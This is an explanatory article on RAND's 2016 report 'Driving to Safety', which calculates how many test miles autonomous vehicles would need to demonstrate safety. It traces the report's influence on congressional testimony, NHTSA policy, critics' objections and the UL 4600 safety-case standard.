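# The influence of Kalra and Paddock's "Driving to Safety" on autonomous-vehicle policy and industry

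## What did the 2016 report calculate, and what did it recommend?

An autonomous vehicle performs the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under stated conditions. In April 2016 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organization, published *Driving to Safety*, a short report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock on how many miles such vehicles would have to drive on real roads to show statistically that they are safe. They calculated that it would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not prove safety before release, and called for other ways to demonstrate it and for regulation that changes as evidence comes in. A revised version appeared that September in the journal *Transportation Research Part A*. The argument still circulates, and a December 2025 post on the blog Schneier on Security, *AI vs.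 Human Drivers*, reprints the whole abstract.

Kalra, an information scientist, co-directed RAND's center for decision making under uncertainty and had co-written RAND's guide to autonomous vehicles for policymakers. Paddock was the statistician. According to NORC (2019), the research institute that later hired her, she spent 20 years at RAND, including five leading its Statistics Group, and her interests are mainly in health care and drug policy. RAND funded the study from donations and its own income. Kalra disclosed that her spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless-car project, and stated that neither her spouse nor Google had influenced the report.

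Google then had the most on-road experience with autonomous vehicles. Its fleet, 55 vehicles in early 2016, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009, nearly always with a trained operator at the wheel, and had been in 11 crashes. Companies were citing totals like this to lawmakers. On March 15, 2016, four weeks before the report came out, the head of Google's project told a Senate committee that its cars had driven about 1.4 million autonomous miles and been in 17 minor crashes (Urmson 2016, *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson*). Mary Cummings, a Duke University roboticist at the same hearing, was unimpressed, and said that New York taxis take a day and a half to cover the 2 million miles Google advertised (Cummings 2016, *Testimony of Mary Cummings*).

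Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death every 92 million miles. Google's autonomous cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a death. Human drivers would on average have caused about 0.014 deaths over that distance, so Google's record gave almost no information about whether its cars were less likely to kill people. Researchers at Virginia Tech had already compared the fleet with human drivers and could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles the cars would have to drive to support such a conclusion.

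### The three calculations

The most generous case is a fleet that never kills anyone. Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile and R = 1 − F the chance of getting through that mile without one. The chance of n clean miles in a row is then R multiplied by itself n times. If the fleet were really as dangerous as the benchmark, a long enough clean run would be very unlikely, and observing one would justify rejecting that possibility. For a confidence level C, which at 95% allows a wrong verdict of "safe enough" one time in 20, the formula is

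n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and R = 99.9999989%, n is 275 million miles. Dividing three by the failure rate gives about the same result, so a fleet has to drive about three times the average human distance between deaths. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for individual components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

Real fleets will have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock next asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to a given precision. If a fleet records x deaths, chance alone makes the count uncertain by roughly √x, and the 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is 1.96/√x. A 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

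Their remaining question is the one most people have in mind: are the vehicles safer than human drivers? Write h for the human death rate and r for the fleet's true rate. The miles needed are

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

The figure 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and 0.842 sets the statistical power, the chance of detecting a real improvement, at 80%. For a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, the result is 11 billion miles. Dropping the power term gives 5 billion, but a test of that length would miss the improvement half the time.

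A larger improvement takes fewer miles to demonstrate because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. If A is the fractional improvement, the mileage is proportional to (1 − A)/A², which equals 380 for a 5% improvement, 20 for 20%, and 2 for 50%. Kalra and Paddock thus arrive at 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement, a number they call "almost ludicrous." A 50% improvement requires about 1.1 billion miles.

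The formula should not be used much beyond that point. It relies on a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock use only when more than 30 failures are expected, and expected deaths no longer meet that condition once the improvement exceeds about 30%. For a 90% improvement, the formula gives about 70 million miles, but by the failure-free calculation, even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles to reach 95% confidence.

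Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so testing their rates requires proportionally fewer miles.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no worse than the human one, with no failures (95% confidence) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
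| Its own rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

In *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect*, a 2015 RAND commentary for the *New York Times*, Kalra argued that even crashes were too rare to compare driverless cars with human drivers simply by driving the cars around. The 2016 report revised this view, stating that crash performance "seems possible to assess" this way within some years.

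### What the figures assume

The years in the table assume a fleet of 100 vehicles driving around the clock, every day of the year, at an average of 25 miles per hour, which comes to 21.9 million miles a year. That fleet was larger than any known at the time, but the time required depends heavily on fleet size. A few months earlier, in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), first printed in *USA Today*, Kalra had given the same 275 million miles and about 12 years for 100 cars, and added that 10,000 cars would need six weeks. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 cars would cover 11 billion miles in about five years. But a company can gather the miles quickly only after it has put thousands of vehicles on the road, and by then the decision that the miles were supposed to inform has already been made.

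The human benchmark is a national average for all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, because the report considers vehicles that can drive anywhere a person can. Kalra and Paddock treat this rate as a known constant, though they acknowledge that it is neither known exactly nor constant. A single year's data give only an estimate of the true rate, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Accounting for this uncertainty would increase the mileage required.

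The calculations also assume that the vehicle does not change during testing. The April report does not discuss this assumption. In the journal version, *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) acknowledge that developers will improve the software as testing exposes its faults, and that more miles may then be necessary because the technology will have changed. They add in a footnote that test miles must match the conditions of human driving, so if a tenth of human driving happens in snow, a tenth of the test driving must too.

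Fewer miles could be enough if society agreed to admit vehicles that were at most slightly worse than human drivers, while expecting them to be better. Kalra and Paddock cite a clinical-trials textbook for the method, called a non-inferiority test, but give no figures. By their formula, a fleet truly 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 2.8 billion miles to show that it is no more than 20% worse, a quarter of the 11 billion needed to show that it is safer.

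### The two recommendations

The advice takes up less than two pages. Kalra and Paddock recommend that developers and independent testers supplement road testing with other methods, and they list accelerated testing, virtual testing and simulation, mathematical modeling, scenario and behavior tests, pilot studies, and focused testing of hardware and software. They give no more than three citations for any of these. They do not say how much evidence each method yields or how to combine them, and they expect that even together the methods may fail to establish safety before release. In September, Kalra wrote in RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016), a commentary for *Newsweek*, that no simulation, model or other method of proving safety existed. The report was therefore recommending methods that still had to be developed or validated.

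Because of that remaining uncertainty, the report's second recommendation is adaptive regulation, meaning rules designed from the outset to generate knowledge, review it and use it. For example, pilot studies could generate knowledge, scheduled safety boards could review it, and regulators could then modify safety requirements. The pilot studies would need partnerships in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. Kalra and Paddock cite a 2015 article by the drug regulator Hans-Georg Eichler and colleagues for the general idea. It describes adaptive licensing, in which an agency first approves a medicine for a narrow group of patients and revises the approval as results come in. Kalra and Paddock don't develop the parallel, and the report doesn't specify an agency to run the reviews, a schedule, or a threshold for tightening or relaxing a requirement.

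### How the figures traveled

In RAND's 2016 press release, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety*, Paddock said that even 10 million miles of driving by a fleet would not support "statistical conclusions about safety and reliability." This is certainly true for deaths, since human drivers would cause about one death in every ten tests of that length. But the claim is too strong for crashes. Human drivers have about 19 reported crashes in 10 million miles, and a fleet with half that crash rate would have roughly a three-in-four chance of showing that its rate was lower at 95% confidence.

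Press coverage simplified the report further. *Fortune* headlined Sherman's (2016) story *It's Impossible to Find Out If Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, although the text mentions the call for other methods. Scientific American wrote that 100 cars would have to drive 275 million miles without failure "to meet the safety standards of today's vehicles in terms of deaths." Those miles are needed to show that a fleet meets the standard, which it might do from its first day. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, on the trade site engineering.com, misstates the 5-billion-mile result as 500 billion, though it gives the correct duration of 225 years. At the report's pace, 500 billion miles would take nearly 23,000 years.

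Cummings told the senators that, according to RAND, verifying that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers would take 275 million fatality-free miles. She inferred a need for "a significantly accelerated self-driving testing program," with federal leadership and tests of extreme conditions, whereas Kalra and Paddock read the same number as a reason to stop relying on mileage.

### The objections of Hars and Templeton

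Alexander Hars, writing on the site Driverless Future in September 2016, called the report's statements "untenable." One of his corrections is sound. The report should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people and so deaths are not independent events. Using 2015 data, he calculates a rate of 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which slightly raises the requirement to 291 million failure-free miles.

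His main argument is that a car much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, so data on minor crashes, which are more common, can show whether the car is safer long before data on deaths can. Safety engineers had the same idea within a week of the report's publication. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a specialist mailing list, Peter Bishop (2016) noted that seat belts and air bags will continue to keep crashes from becoming fatal, and he read from the report's graph that about a million miles would be enough to assess crashes. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied under the same title within half an hour that this would hold only if the cars drove under the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

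The report gives crash and injury figures too, so Hars is wrong to treat its case as built on deaths alone. But he has found a real gap, because the report never uses data on one kind of failure to estimate the rate of another. How much the gap matters depends on whether the ratio of fatal to minor crashes is the same for self-driving cars as for human drivers. Hars grants that the correlation will "certainly" differ for self-driving cars but finds it hard to imagine that it differs in the dangerous direction. That is a reasonable guess, but confirming it requires a record of severe crashes, which brings back much of the original problem. Crash data can justify growing confidence well before 275 million miles, but they cannot by themselves support a claim about the death rate with 95% confidence.

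Hars also objects that miles are a poor unit. Interstate highways carried about a quarter of US mileage in 2015 but had only about 12% of fatal crashes, so a company can accumulate easy miles there. He would rather count hours driven or intersections crossed. The journal version's footnote on representative conditions partly addresses this objection. He adds that a fixed failure rate is the wrong model because software improves after every failure and an operator can ground a whole fleet at once. The premise is correct, and the journal version shares it, but every software update also potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Hars accuses regulators and safety advocates of ignoring the harm of waiting too long. Kalra and Paddock agree that delay is harmful, and they describe a test that misses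 a real improvement as a serious error that would needlessly prolong the risks of human driving.

In July 2017, after hearing Kalra speak, technology writer Brad Templeton published *You don't need to drive a billion miles to test a robocar* on Brad Ideas. He argued that the goal is to decide that a car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, not to prove that it is 10% safer. Society licenses teenagers on a basic test, knowing that they will drive worse than experienced adults, and withdraws the license if their record is bad. Templeton would treat software the same way. It would first be tested in simulation, on test tracks and with safety drivers, then released and carefully tracked. If it had too many accidents, it would be restricted to easier areas or supervised driving.

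Templeton acknowledges that Kalra and Paddock never called testing impossible and that the press and commentators had exaggerated their claim. His "not much worse" standard is in substance the non-inferiority test that they mention briefly but do not calculate. It reduces the required testing less than he implies, since ruling out that a fleet is twice as deadly as human drivers still takes at least 137 million miles without a death. His scheme relies on the fact that a very dangerous system can be detected much sooner than a good one can be shown to be safe. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would kill someone about every 9 million miles. Monitored release is therefore a workable way to limit harm, provided that the public accepts some risk while the evidence accumulates.

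The two sides favor similar policies. Templeton's staged release is much like the report's pilot studies and scheduled reviews, and Kalra later moved closer to his position. The slides for her talk *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles Amid Uncertainty* reuse the report's curve to show which differences in safety a regulator could detect after 60 million miles and after 240 million. She presents this as a tradeoff between risk and information and favors a graduated approach.

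### Four grades of influence

The recommendations are so general that later events can match them without having been influenced by the report. Any claim that the report changed policy or practice therefore needs a grade for the strength of its evidence.

- Direct citation: a law's supporting documents, a standard, a regulator's paper or a company's publication names the report or its figures. This proves that the writers knew the work. Whether it altered their decision is a further question, and Cummings's testimony shows that a citation can accompany a different conclusion.
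- The authors' own testimony: Kalra or Paddock put the argument to decision-makers in person, as Kalra did before the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Self-Driving Cars* hearing. This establishes that legislators had the argument in front of them.
- Influence through later work: a decision-maker relies on a study that builds on the report. One candidate for that role is RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, which estimates the lives saved by introducing cars only 10% safer than the average human driver.
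- Resemblance without a documented link: a rule or practice fits a recommendation, but no record connects the two. Simulation is the obvious trap. Google's software was already driving more than 3 million simulated miles a day in March 2016, before the report recommended simulation to anyone.

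## How did legislators and regulators use the report?

Congress heard the argument of *Driving to Safety* mainly from Kalra herself. She testified before a Senate appropriations subcommittee in November 2016, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee in February 2017, and a House appropriations subcommittee that May, when she presented *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (2017). Her written statements for the first two hearings cite the 2016 report, so legislators had certainly been told about it. How they used it is less clear, because few of them asked how anyone could prove that a car is safe.

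### The Senate hearing of November 2016

Senator Susan Collins of Maine chaired the first hearing, where Kalra testified beside Mark Rosekind, the administrator of NHTSA, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The transcript appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *The Automated and Self-Driving Vehicle Revolution* (2016). Two months before the hearing, the Department of Transportation had issued the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. Under the policy, the department asked developers to explain to NHTSA how they handled 15 safety topics, including cybersecurity, ethics, and where and when the vehicle could drive itself. The policy was voluntary and did not set a test for vehicles to pass.

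Kalra told the senators that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would have to drive 5 billion miles to prove it, which would take 100 test vehicles 225 years. The report's 5 billion figure does not account for statistical power, and 11 billion would have been the better number. She added that Americans drive 8 billion miles every day, so the safety of autonomous vehicles might become clear very quickly once they were widely used. The arithmetic supports this, since autonomous vehicles driving only 1% of national mileage would cover 11 billion miles in under five months.

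Her written statement repeats the report's list of other methods almost word for word and says that none of them was yet a demonstrated and accepted way of proving safety. She therefore defended the federal guidelines. She argued that it was reasonable for them to specify no test, because nobody knew how to test autonomous vehicles, and to set no safety threshold, because Americans disagreed about how safe the vehicles should be. In the meantime, she recommended data sharing among developers and pilot studies that start in easy conditions and expand as the vehicles prove safe.

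Collins's first question to Kalra was about older drivers and insurance premiums. Jack Reed, the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, asked about hacking and about the millions of Americans who drive for a living. Later questions covered state rules, distracted driving, energy use and what a car should do when every option is bad. No senator asked how many test miles would be enough or what evidence could replace them.

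Two exchanges with Kalra came close to using the report. Steve Daines said 95% of roads in his state, Montana, are rural, and asked how to lower the risk on roads with gravel, snow, wildlife and no maps. Kalra answered that developers should test in those environments. Reed asked whether NHTSA's guidance covered the right subjects. Kalra called the guidance admirable but warned that a developer could follow it and still produce an unsafe car, because "no one really knows how to prove safety in advance." Reed then turned to the next witness.

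### The House testimony of February 2017

The report's argument was more relevant to the House hearing on February 14, 2017, which was about testing. Robert Latta, the subcommittee's chairman, said in his opening statement that carmakers test conventional cars for thousands and sometimes hundreds of thousands of miles before selling them. That is at most a few thousandths of the 275 million failure-free miles in the report.

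In her written statement, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Kalra (2017) named three obstacles. There was no proven, practical way to test autonomous vehicles' safety before widespread use, and no consensus on how safe they should be. The real-world driving that would make them safer would also expose people to the risks the technology was supposed to reduce.

On the first obstacle, she went further than the 2016 report, which had only listed alternatives to road testing. She examined several and found each inadequate. A driving test like the one people take can show basic skill, but not safety in all the conditions a car will encounter. Existing standards for automotive electronics assume a human driver who can correct errors. Running the software silently while a person drives, as Tesla planned to do, could gather evidence from a large fleet within months,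 but nobody had validated the method.

Kalra also pointed out that NHTSA had published a safety figure that readers could not check. In its investigation of a fatal Tesla crash, the agency found 40% fewer crashes that deployed airbags in cars with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system than in earlier Teslas, but it gave neither the statistical significance of the difference nor the miles driven by each group. She noted that the difference could well have been real, given the many millions of Autopilot miles on record.

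Kalra thought it sensible to allow autonomous vehicles on the road once they were judged safer than the average human driver. She also saw a case for allowing them earlier, if early use would improve them faster and so save more lives in the long run. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, was less sure that the public would accept even the first standard. He asked the subcommittee whether people would accept 34,999 deaths a year caused by machines if human drivers caused 35,000. He suspected that they would not, and that machines might have to be safer than human drivers by some margin that nobody yet knew.

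Kalra mainly proposed a regulatory framework that would increase the public's exposure to autonomous vehicles in stages. Pilot projects in controlled settings might need only a modest level of demonstrated safety, while widespread consumer use would require a higher one. She compared this to drug approval, in which each phase of testing exposes more people and sets stricter requirements, and cited earlier work by Eichler and colleagues on adaptive licensing. Developers, academics or regulators could devise the test methods, but someone independent had to validate them. The proposal addresses part of what the 2016 report had left open by making NHTSA responsible for the framework and tying each expansion to safety criteria, but it gives no numbers for those criteria and no timetable for reviewing them.

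She supported it with the history of airbags. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that they would save about 9,000 lives a year. By the 2000s it counted 2,000 to 3,000 a year, partly because far more people wore seat belts than expected. Early airbags also killed 291 people by NHTSA's count, mainly because they inflated with enough force to protect an unbelted adult man, which made them dangerous to children and small women. Regulators learned this only after airbags were in wide use. The example suits her argument because airbags are much simpler than autonomous vehicles and engineers could test them in a laboratory.

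### What the House members took up

Some of the companies at the hearing were more confident about road testing than Kalra was. Michael Ableson of General Motors said that the company's test vehicles, which then numbered more than 50, would provide "statistically significant data" to prove that they could operate without a human driver. At the pace the 2016 report assumes, 50 cars would cover about 11 million miles a year and need 25 years to reach 275 million. They could have produced useful evidence about crashes in that time, but not about deaths. No member asked Ableson whether he meant data on crashes or on deaths.

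Pratt's position was closer to RAND's. He told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that millions of test miles were necessary but probably not sufficient, especially if the routes were easy, and that developers would also need billions of simulated miles. He wanted regulators to accept simulated miles as equivalent to real ones if the simulation was valid. He did not mention the 2016 report, and his company was building its own simulator, so it had little need for RAND to suggest the idea.

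The clearest use of Kalra's argument came in an exchange about exemptions. Federal safety standards assume a human driver, so a car without a steering wheel or pedals cannot meet all of them. NHTSA could exempt such vehicles, but only 2,500 a year for two years. Debbie Dingell of Michigan asked the witnesses whether a larger exemption program could be an interim route to deployment. The witnesses from GM, Volvo and Lyft said yes. Kalra said "maybe." She saw no sign that anyone would soon reach the limit. She also said that companies usually seek an exemption by arguing that their vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets the standards, and that there was no way to show this. Dingell called this an important point, and Pratt said Toyota had the same concerns.

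The size of the cap also matters. At the report's assumed pace, 2,500 vehicles would drive about 550 million miles a year. They could reach 275 million miles in six months, but that distance would show that their death rate was no higher than human drivers' only if nobody died. Showing a death rate 20% lower than human drivers' would take them 20 years. Raising the cap would produce evidence faster, but it would also expose more people to the vehicles before the evidence was in.

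That September the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the cap in yearly steps to 100,000 vehicles per manufacturer. The Senate never passed it. Like Kalra's proposal, the bill would have increased exposure in stages, but its stages were set by date, while hers required vehicles to meet stricter safety criteria. That requirement was central to her argument, so the bill is weak evidence that she had persuaded the House.

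Doris Matsui of California asked what each level of government should regulate. Kalra answered that federal rules should set both the test methods and the safety thresholds for each level of deployment, and that until then the federal government should help states write rules that did not contradict one another. The industry witnesses mostly wanted less regulation than Kalra proposed. Anders Karrberg of Volvo asked Congress to avoid traditional rulemaking and objected to third-party certification. When David McKinley of West Virginia asked whether any provision existed for independent certification, Ableson knew of none. Kalra's call for independently validated tests therefore had little support from the other witnesses. Members could send the witnesses further questions in writing, but according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's printed record, Kalra submitted no answers.

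### The Enemy of Good

Later in 2017 RAND published *The Enemy of Good*, in which Kalra and her colleague David Groves estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect vehicles. They compared allowing autonomous vehicles on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model projects road deaths over several decades under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how quickly people adopt the vehicles and how quickly the vehicles improve. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all of these scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands more.

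This result has two causes. Vehicles that are 10% safer prevent some deaths from the first day, while under the stricter policies people go on driving themselves. Early release also gives the vehicles more driving experience, which in the model helps them improve sooner. Kalra had made both points to Congress without numbers. In the February testimony she warned that requiring near perfection could prevent vehicles from ever reaching it, because they would not get the driving experience they needed to improve.

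The study changed the emphasis of RAND's message. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock had told policymakers that they could not know from test-driving how safe the vehicles were. In the new study, RAND told them that a long delay would probably lead to more deaths. The two claims are consistent but awkward to apply together. By the 2016 formula, a fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show that it is 10% safer than human drivers, more than four times the distance needed to show a 20% improvement, so a regulator could not confirm before release that a vehicle had met the 10% threshold. The new study's model assumes that the vehicles really are slightly safer, and a regulator who wrongly believed that they were would get a different result.

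Kalra had also told the House how early release could backfire. If demonstrably unsafe vehicles reached the road, the public might demand their removal, and developers would lose the experience that early release was supposed to provide. This risk is a good reason to combine the case for early release with her proposal for stages. A company that wants permission to deploy can easily quote the first without the second, and has an incentive to do so.

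### Adaptive regulation in practice

The federal policy of September 2016 had some features of the adaptive regulation that the report recommended. Rosekind promised the Senate Appropriations Committee that the department would review and update the policy every year, and listed 23 next steps. He argued that ordinary rulemaking could not keep up, since rules on stability control, rear cameras and advanced airbags had taken six, eight and ten years.

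The policy came out five months after *Driving to Safety*, so the paper could have influenced it, but the hearing provides evidence only of a resemblance between the two. Rosekind attributed the annual review to the pace of the technology, public comments and the agency's own experience, and he did not mention RAND. His agency had also spent the nine months before publication consulting companies, academics, states and safety groups.

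The policy was also incomplete, because developers' letters to NHTSA would describe how they approached safety rather than show how safely their vehicles drove. The department revised the policy in 2017, 2018 and 2020, but none of the new versions set a test or a safety threshold.

NHTSA later considered two more structured approaches, but neither led to a rule. In October 2018 it asked for comments on a national pilot program for vehicles with high or full automation, which was close to the pilot studies that Kalra had recommended. In December 2020 it asked for comments on a framework for judging the safety of automated driving systems. That notice cites RAND's 2018 framework for measuring safety, so "Driving to Safety" may have influenced it indirectly, through RAND's later work.

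AV STEP, a voluntary national program that NHTSA proposed in January 2025, came closest to the report's design. Companies would have submitted independent assessments of their safety processes and reported regularly on their operations, and NHTSA could have set terms for each company's participation. The program would have made permission depend on evidence, which the 2016 policy did not do. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2026.

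Since June 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it has amended the order several times. In April 2025 the Department of Transportation announced a new framework that eased some of these reporting requirements and opened an existing exemption program to vehicles built in the United States. Federal regulators now collect evidence and revise their rules, but they have no fixed schedule for making decisions based on crash data and no set criteria that a fleet must meet before it grows.

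States began producing evidence earlier, but choosing the right kind proved hard. California required companies to report disengagements, the times when the software hands control to the test driver or the driver takes it. Google's rate fell from about one in 600 miles in late 2014 to one in 2,800 a year later. Kalra cited the drop as a sign of improvement, but warned in a footnote that the figure is a poor measure of safety because it is unclear what level of risk leads a driver to intervene and whether all drivers apply the same standard.

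Pratt told the House subcommittee that publishing the figures gave companies a reason to test on easy roads, where their scores would look better. Ableson disagreed, noting that GM tested in difficult conditions and made its data public anyway. Both can be right, since GM's willingness to test in San Francisco does not remove the incentive for other companies. Pennsylvania's 2016 draft policy instead required companies to show, before testing without a human driver, that the system could fully control the vehicle under all driving conditions. Kalra compared this requirement to a road test and said it did not demonstrate safety.

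## How did the report bear on safety cases and UL 4600?

*Driving to Safety* told developers to add other methods to road testing but did not explain how to combine the results into one judgment. One way to do so is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In April 2020 Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards organization, published UL 4600, a standard for judging the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Its principal author, Philip Koopman, had cited the 2016 report a year earlier, but there is little sign that the report shaped the standard.

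### A small safety case

The scope text for the third edition of UL 4600 gives the example of a vehicle whose operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to drive itself) excludes snow (UL, 2023). The safety case must still cover the possibility of unforecast snow during a trip.

The claim is that such snow does not make the vehicle unacceptably dangerous. The argument is that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and that snow is so rare where it operates that an occasional stopped car adds little risk. The evidence could include track tests of the stopping maneuver and records of how often it snows.

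Road miles can test the assumption that snow stops are rare. If the argument assumes at most one per 100,000 miles, about 300,000 miles without one would support that assumption at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic that produced the 275 million miles. The report's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would cover that distance in five days, but driving in July would not test an assumption about snow. The miles need to support only this narrow claim about an event common enough to count, rather than the whole claim that the vehicle is safe.

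### What UL 4600 requires

The first edition of UL 4600 ran to 281 pages, most of them lists of things a developer might forget. Each clause states a requirement and then lists prompts, which range from mandatory to recommended. The prompts include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tire treads lying on fresh asphalt, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A developer can exclude a situation from the operational design domain, but must then argue that the exclusion does not create unacceptable risk.

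UL 4600 sets no required mileage, pass-fail criteria or acceptable level of risk, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. Koopman told *Mobility Engineering* that it standardizes "the safety case" rather than the product. Developers had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it, so UL left them free to choose both. The standard also treats how much risk society should accept as a matter of law and policy. Kalra had defended the 2016 federal guidelines on much the same grounds.

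A company first audits its own safety case and then submits it to an independent assessor. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman explains that the assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor can come from inside the company, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. The assessor then reports how far the case conforms to the standard without disclosing its contents. Companies receive no certificate for conforming, and they can use the standard simply as guidance. According to UL Standards & Engagement, Waymo and Aurora refer to the standard in their safety-case documents.

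Under UL 4600, operating data enter the safety case through safety performance indicators. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Koopman defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its argument. In the snow example, the threshold could be one stop per 100,000 miles, and a hard winter could push the rate past it. For rare events, the company has to look at the whole fleet. If it has allowed for one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometers, a single incident may be consistent with the claim, while several would suggest that the claim is wrong.

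This resembles the report's adaptive regulation because in both, someone decides beforehand what evidence would force a change. But under UL 4600 the company decides, while Kalra and Paddock wanted regulators to do it.

### Can a good safety case be wrong?

The main objection to safety cases is that one can persuade its readers without predicting how many people the vehicle will hurt. This can easily happen under UL 4600. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that whoever creates the safety case also defines what "safe" means in it. The assessor may work for the company, and the public may never see the document. Two companies could conform to the standard and have very different crash rates.

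In a 2020 post on "positive trust balance," Koopman and Michael Wagner, his colleague at the safety company Edge Case Research, conceded that nobody knows how to prove that technology based on machine learning will be safe. On release day, a developer can know only that its vehicle appears safe. They would therefore also require rigorous engineering, a company culture that is open about safety, and continual feedback from vehicles in use.

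This feedback is Koopman's answer to the charge that a safety case predicts nothing. A safety case with thresholds contains predictions that experience can show to be false. That seems right, but predictions about deaths could be refuted only by the same rare events that made test-driving so slow, and only after release. Indicators based on more frequent events, such as failures to detect pedestrians, would give earlier warning if the developer has correctly judged how they relate to serious crashes.

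### Where the argument against testing alone came from

The argument that testing alone cannot demonstrate very high levels of safety was more than 20 years old when "Driving to Safety" appeared in 2016. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that experiments could not feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software. The same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument, using commercial aviation as their example. As Strigini summarizes it, the flying done before certification provides almost no evidence for a claimed accident probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion accident-free hours, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flight by one aircraft. Peter Ladkin, a safety engineer, was disappointed to find that "Driving to Safety" mentions neither 1993 paper.

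Koopman and Wagner (2016) made their own estimate for cars in the slides for *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. New York's 13,437 medallion taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one every 134 million miles. Koopman and Wagner proposed testing for at least three times that distance, about 400 million miles. The slides date from the same year as the RAND report and use different data, so their estimate appears to be independent of RAND's.

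Koopman cited Kalra and Paddock in a March 2019 blog post, *The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, excerpted from a paper he wrote with Aaron Kane and Jennifer Black. He credited them with the rule that testing must last roughly 3 to 10 times the acceptable interval between dangerous failures, and credited the two 1993 papers with the conclusion that this can be infeasible. Using 2016 death rates, he calculated that a test would need to cover 255 million miles if no one dies, 403 million if one person dies, and 535 million if two do.

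He also has reasons beyond the size of these numbers for not relying on miles. Developers fix the faults they find on the road, but if rare hazards are nearly unlimited in number, removing them one at a time barely improves safety. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a developer relying on testing alone would have to restart the mileage count after every fix. The cars in a fleet do not fail independently, because they run the same software and many of them can encounter a blizzard or a street full of Halloween costumes at once. Simulation avoids the driving, but somebody still has to know which rare events to simulate.

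In the 2022 talk *Test-centric safety assurance*, Koopman also rejected phased deployment as a way to build up proof of safety, and called driverless "safety testing" unsafe. Kalra's proposals to Congress, by contrast, depended on expanding use in stages.

On March 28, 2019, the same month as Koopman's post, UL announced that it had drafted UL 4600. Koopman therefore knew the report while the standard was being developed, but this does not show that the report affected any clause. Mobility Engineering traces the project to a talk Wagner gave at a UL event in April 2018, a month after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and does not mention RAND. Safety cases were also already in use earlier, and UL 4600 takes its definition from a British defense standard. This evidence shows only a resemblance between the report's call for other methods and the content of UL 4600.

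### Uber's commissions

In the summer of 2017, Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND for a framework for measuring safety, and Kalra was one of the four researchers who wrote it. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal et al., 2018) organized measurements by setting (simulation, closed course or public road) and by stage of the vehicle's life. It placed a "demonstration" stage between development and deployment. In this stage, companies would run targeted tests, perhaps under a common protocol, and could show outsiders the results.

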